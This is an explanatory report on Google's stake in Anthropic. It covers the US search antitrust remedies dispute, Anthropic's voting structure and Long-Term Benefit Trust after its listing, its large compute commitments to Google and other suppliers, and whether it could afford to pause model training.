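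The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over its search engine. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default on their products, which made it hard for competitors to reach users. Anthropic had no part in these contracts.

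Under US antitrust law, however, a court that finds an illegal monopoly can ban the conduct that maintained it and also restrict otherwise lawful conduct, to restore competition and stop the company from monopolising the same market again. The government argued that Google might use AI to protect its position in search. People can ask a chatbot many of the questions they would type into a search engine, so an AI developer could become a competitor. An investor in that developer might discourage it from competing, or gain from its success if it did.

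On November 20, 2024, the government set out its demands in the Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024). It wanted to force Google to sell the Chrome browser, stop paying for default positions, and sell its interests in companies with competing AI products that answer users' questions. It also wanted to ban Google from acquiring new interests in such companies.

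The demand that Google sell its AI investments was only loosely connected to the court's findings. Judge Mehta had examined Google's distribution contracts, not its investments, and Google's stake in Anthropic gave it no voting rights. The government therefore based its case for the sale on what Google might do later.

### Anthropic's objection

On February 14, 2025, Anthropic asked the court for permission to take part in the remedies hearing. It said the Justice Department's proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* quotes Anthropic's argument that a forced, expedited sale could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money for new products.

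Anthropic also told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage, Godoy reported for Reuters. The order would have bound only Google, so Microsoft could have kept its much larger investment in OpenAI. A remedy meant to help Google's search competitors could therefore have weakened Anthropic, one of those competitors.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor. Its argument about price depends partly on how quickly Google would have had to sell, because buyers can demand a discount from an owner who faces a deadline. A sale over several years would have done less damage, although Anthropic would still have lost further investment from Google. The law firm Mintz (2025) quotes Google's broader objection that the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence".

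The government opposed Anthropic's request to submit written testimony from its co-founder Tom Brown. But it did not object to a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*.

### From a forced sale to advance notice

On March 7, 2025, the government dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments. The Justice Department explained in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it proposed that Google give notice before making new deals. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust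 Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep what it already owned.

The notice rule would have applied when Google invested in, collaborated with or acquired an actual or potential competitor in search. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act already requires companies to report certain large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department, but it generally does not apply to purchases of non-voting shares. The proposed rule could therefore have covered investments like Google's in Anthropic that would not otherwise have to be reported. It would have given the government time to examine a deal, but no automatic power to stop it.

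The change came less than two months after President Trump took office. *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, attributes it to the political climate. The paper also argues that opening up search requires enforcement against the wider AI industry as well. A general retreat from enforcement does not fully explain the change, though, because the same filing still demanded the sale of Chrome. Anthropic's warning about the harm to competition is closer to the reason the government gave.

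Anthropic opposed the notice rule too. On April 4, Mehta denied its request to give input at the remedies stage (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). Anthropic and two technology industry groups nevertheless submitted a filing in May, probably the kind of friend-of-the-court brief that the government had said it would accept. They argued that the rule could deter Google from investing in smaller AI companies and leave app developers and users with fewer options (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Says DOJ Proposal to Monitor Google’s AI Investments Would Harm Competition*).

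### The court's ruling and the appeals

By the time Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, the government had dropped its request that he make Google sell its AI investments. Google kept its Anthropic shares and was able to buy more in 2026. The main remedies concerned distribution contracts and search data.

Mehta also refused to order the sale of Chrome or a conditional sale of the Android operating system, and wrote that the government had "overreached", according to the text of the ruling in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. But the ruling's restrictions cover the Gemini app as well as search, and they bar Google from using its distribution contracts to stop a partner from offering a competing AI product. A phone maker that installs Gemini under a contract with Google can therefore install Claude too. This protects Anthropic as a competitor of Google but does not change Google's position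 as its investor.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made these remedies binding in its *Final Judgment* (2025) on December 5. Both sides then appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states have asked the court to ban Google from paying for default status, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

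Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself, arguing that it won its position through "competition on the merits" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral argument to be held as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, the remedies, including the limits on its Gemini contracts, would lose their legal basis. A government win could end or restrict Google's payments for default positions, but it would be unlikely to revive the proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic stake, which the government abandoned before the remedies hearing.

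## How independent Anthropic is after its stock market listing

Neither the UK review nor the US search case changed Google's rights at Anthropic, so the limits on Google's influence come from Anthropic's charter, which determines who can outvote whom, and from its contracts with suppliers. The contracts matter because Anthropic might defer to a company that has no votes if it could not do without that company's chips or customers.

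### Who has the votes

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the company has five classes of common stock, and only Class A and Class N carry a claim on its value.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
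| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. When the founders agree, they decide the result, and Anthropic warns investors that their Class A votes will usually not change it.

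The founders could still lose their majority. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. But Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the founders' 50.1 percent.

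The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It can elect and remove four Anthropic directors, although Zinner notes that one of those seats requires additional approval. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. The CMA noted in 2024 that none of the trustees had worked at Google. That did not cover Bernanke and Stubbs, who joined in 2026, but neither is known for any connection to Google.

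The Trust can give advice and replace the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This probably means the two groups can change the Trust's powers, rather than reject a particular director. The founders' share has no vote on the Trust's four seats, and the employees' Class E shares vote only on what Popular AI calls specified protections. Mowshowitz expects the balance to shift toward the Trust once enough founders leave.

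Google has no part in any of these votes, although it owns slightly more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined. It has about 1.77 billion shares, while the founders have roughly 240 million Class A shares each, or about 1.7 billion in total. Google's only votes are those the law requires. Delaware corporate law, which governs Anthropic, generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. Google could use such a vote to defend the terms of its shares, but not to influence which models Anthropic builds.

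Google's shares would generally gain votes if Google sold them to an outsider. But even a buyer of the whole stake could not outvote the founders while they agreed with each other, and could not elect the Trust's directors. The buyer's votes would have more influence if the Class F share lapsed, because Class A holders would then decide the general vote.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's commitments for compute and related infrastructure were $895.4 billion in the November 2 version of the prospectus. They rose to $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

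Some of these contracts may never take effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Some suppliers still needed financing, sites or regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion or so, about three quarters of the total, is in firmer commitments. These almost certainly include Google's minimum, since that contract is already running and hard to leave.

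Anthropic's largest disclosed commitments to individual suppliers appear partly in the November prospectus and partly in a confidential September draft. Reuters described the draft in a story that KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion (September) | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
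| Google | At least $121.3 billion (November) | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion (November) | Similar to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion (September) | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion (November) | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| AMD | More than $20 billion (September) | Expected spending on compute |

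Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is about 13.5 percent of the total, but Anthropic depends on Google's technology for more than that, because the Broadcom leases are for TPUs, which are Google's chips. The Google and Broadcom commitments together come to about $282 billion, nearly a third of the total. That share is only a rough guide to Anthropic's reliance on TPUs, because the Broadcom figure is older and Anthropic may spend part of the Google minimum on other cloud services.

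The remaining chips are mostly Amazon's Trainium and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. The capacity Anthropic rents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses Nvidia chips. xAI also develops the competing Grok models, so Anthropic is renting from another rival to depend less on Google and Amazon.

Anthropic also relies on the cloud providers to reach customers, but their marketplaces' share of its revenue fell from 48 percent in the first nine months of 2025 to about 44 percent a year later, EconoTimes reports. This suggests that direct sales were growing a little faster than marketplace sales. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

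Anthropic has close to $250 billion in cash to set against these obligations, minus whatever it has spent since the figures in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz calculates from that prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Zinner cites the final prospectus's estimate that the listing and the private placement added about $117 billion after fees. The total would pay the next year's commitments about three and a half times over. It would cover only a little more than half of what falls due by the end of 2030, so Anthropic has to earn or raise the rest.

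### The arguments for and against independence

Anthropic calls itself an independent company. The evidence for this in the CMA's 2024 decision was that Google had no votes or board seat and that Anthropic had several suppliers and other large investors. That evidence has mostly become stronger since. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than Google does, and the buyers in the November placement included Microsoft, which competes with Google in cloud computing, and Nvidia and AMD, which compete with Google in chips.

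Google also has less financial leverage over Anthropic than it did. An investor can pressure a company that needs its next payment, but the $10 billion Google has yet to pay equals only about 4 percent of Anthropic's cash.

The case that Anthropic is not independent is mainly about compute. It relies on an argument about switching costs, which civil society groups made to the CMA about Amazon and Lina Khan made at the FTC about cloud partnerships in general.

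Anthropic's warnings to investors support part of this case. It expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply and to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", KSL reports. It also warned that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Google will do any of this. It is better evidence that Anthropic could not easily replace the capacity if Google did, because other suppliers have little to spare in a shortage.

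Anthropic responds that it buys from many companies and increasingly builds its own infrastructure, with dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. This protects it from a dispute with a single cloud provider, but less than the number of suppliers suggests. Anthropic still depends on Google's chip designs when it leases through Broadcom, which also has several roles of its own. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the Broadcom financing creates potential conflicts of interest. Some of the newer suppliers also have to borrow before they can deliver. If they fail to deliver, Anthropic will need more from companies that already have data centres, of which Google is one of the largest.

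Cutting Anthropic off would put at risk both Google's cloud contract and the value of its shares in Anthropic, so Google is unlikely to threaten it openly. But a supplier can apply pressure without an open threat, for instance by deciding who gets the newest chips first or what to charge for capacity beyond the contract.

Anthropic sometimes needs extra computing capacity at short notice. According to Radar Digital, it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it attributed the loss mainly to additional short-term compute costs and to accounting expenses with no immediate effect on cash. A long contract does not protect a buyer when it needs extra capacity, because the supplier can set a new price for anything the contract doesn't cover.

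No public evidence shows that Google has used its position in this way. Zinner similarly says that Anthropic's suppliers have rights under their contracts that their shares do not give them, but that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Still, OpenAI at first denied Microsoft's influence, so Anthropic's public silence is not strong evidence that Google has applied no pressure.

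Critics also worry about what Google learns about Anthropic, which is its competitor. Anthropic has to order chips years ahead, so Google can estimate how much computing Anthropic plans to do and when. Google can also see how Claude sells on Vertex AI. Using several suppliers limits what each one can learn about Anthropic's plans. But Google supplies a large part of Anthropic's computing, and it needs technical information from Anthropic to make its chips work well for Claude.

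Google also has slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic, because it benefits when Anthropic succeeds. Suppose a customer chooses Claude over Gemini for a contract that would have earned Google $100 million in profit, and Anthropic earns the same profit on it. Google's stake of about 13.3 percent gives it a claim on roughly $13 million of that, and it may earn more by renting Anthropic the compute. Google therefore loses less than a rival without shares would. The Justice Department raised a similar concern about weakened competition in the search case. Anthropic has no such reason to compete less with Google, because it does not share in Gemini's profits.

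Anthropic's case that it is independent of Google is convincing on votes and money, but its critics have the better case on compute. Google's power there is greatest when Anthropic needs more capacity than it has ordered.

### Whether Anthropic could slow down

Independence also matters for safety, because Anthropic might one day want to stop training a model or keep one from the public, given the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI that it warned investors about. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models become more dangerous faster than the safeguards improve. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion then and about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, and its expenses are now far larger.

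EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in customers and revenue. A pause in training could slow that growth, but Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its chips. Of the $69.8 billion that the November 2 prospectus listed as due within twelve months, only about $4.3 billion came from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions.

Anthropic could, however, switch those chips from training to serving customers, and if demand really does exceed supply, some of them would earn money at once. This would work better for a short pause than a long one. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would need several times as many paying users to fill the rest, and users might leave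 if competitors released better models during the pause.

Anthropic also leaves itself some financial room. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations. He was talking about weak demand, but a deliberate pause would affect the company's finances in much the same way. The cash from the listing gives it more room.

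Shareholders could do little to prevent a pause. The founders and the Trust together choose the whole board, and Popular AI notes that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns. Directors who gave up revenue for safety would also have a legal justification, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

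Whether they would do so is less certain. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. This competitive pressure would exist even if Google owned no shares. The compute contracts add to it by making lost revenue harder to absorb.

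If Anthropic will slow down only together with its competitors, it has to do so without breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press, the claim is based on those statements, not on Google's shareholding in Anthropic.
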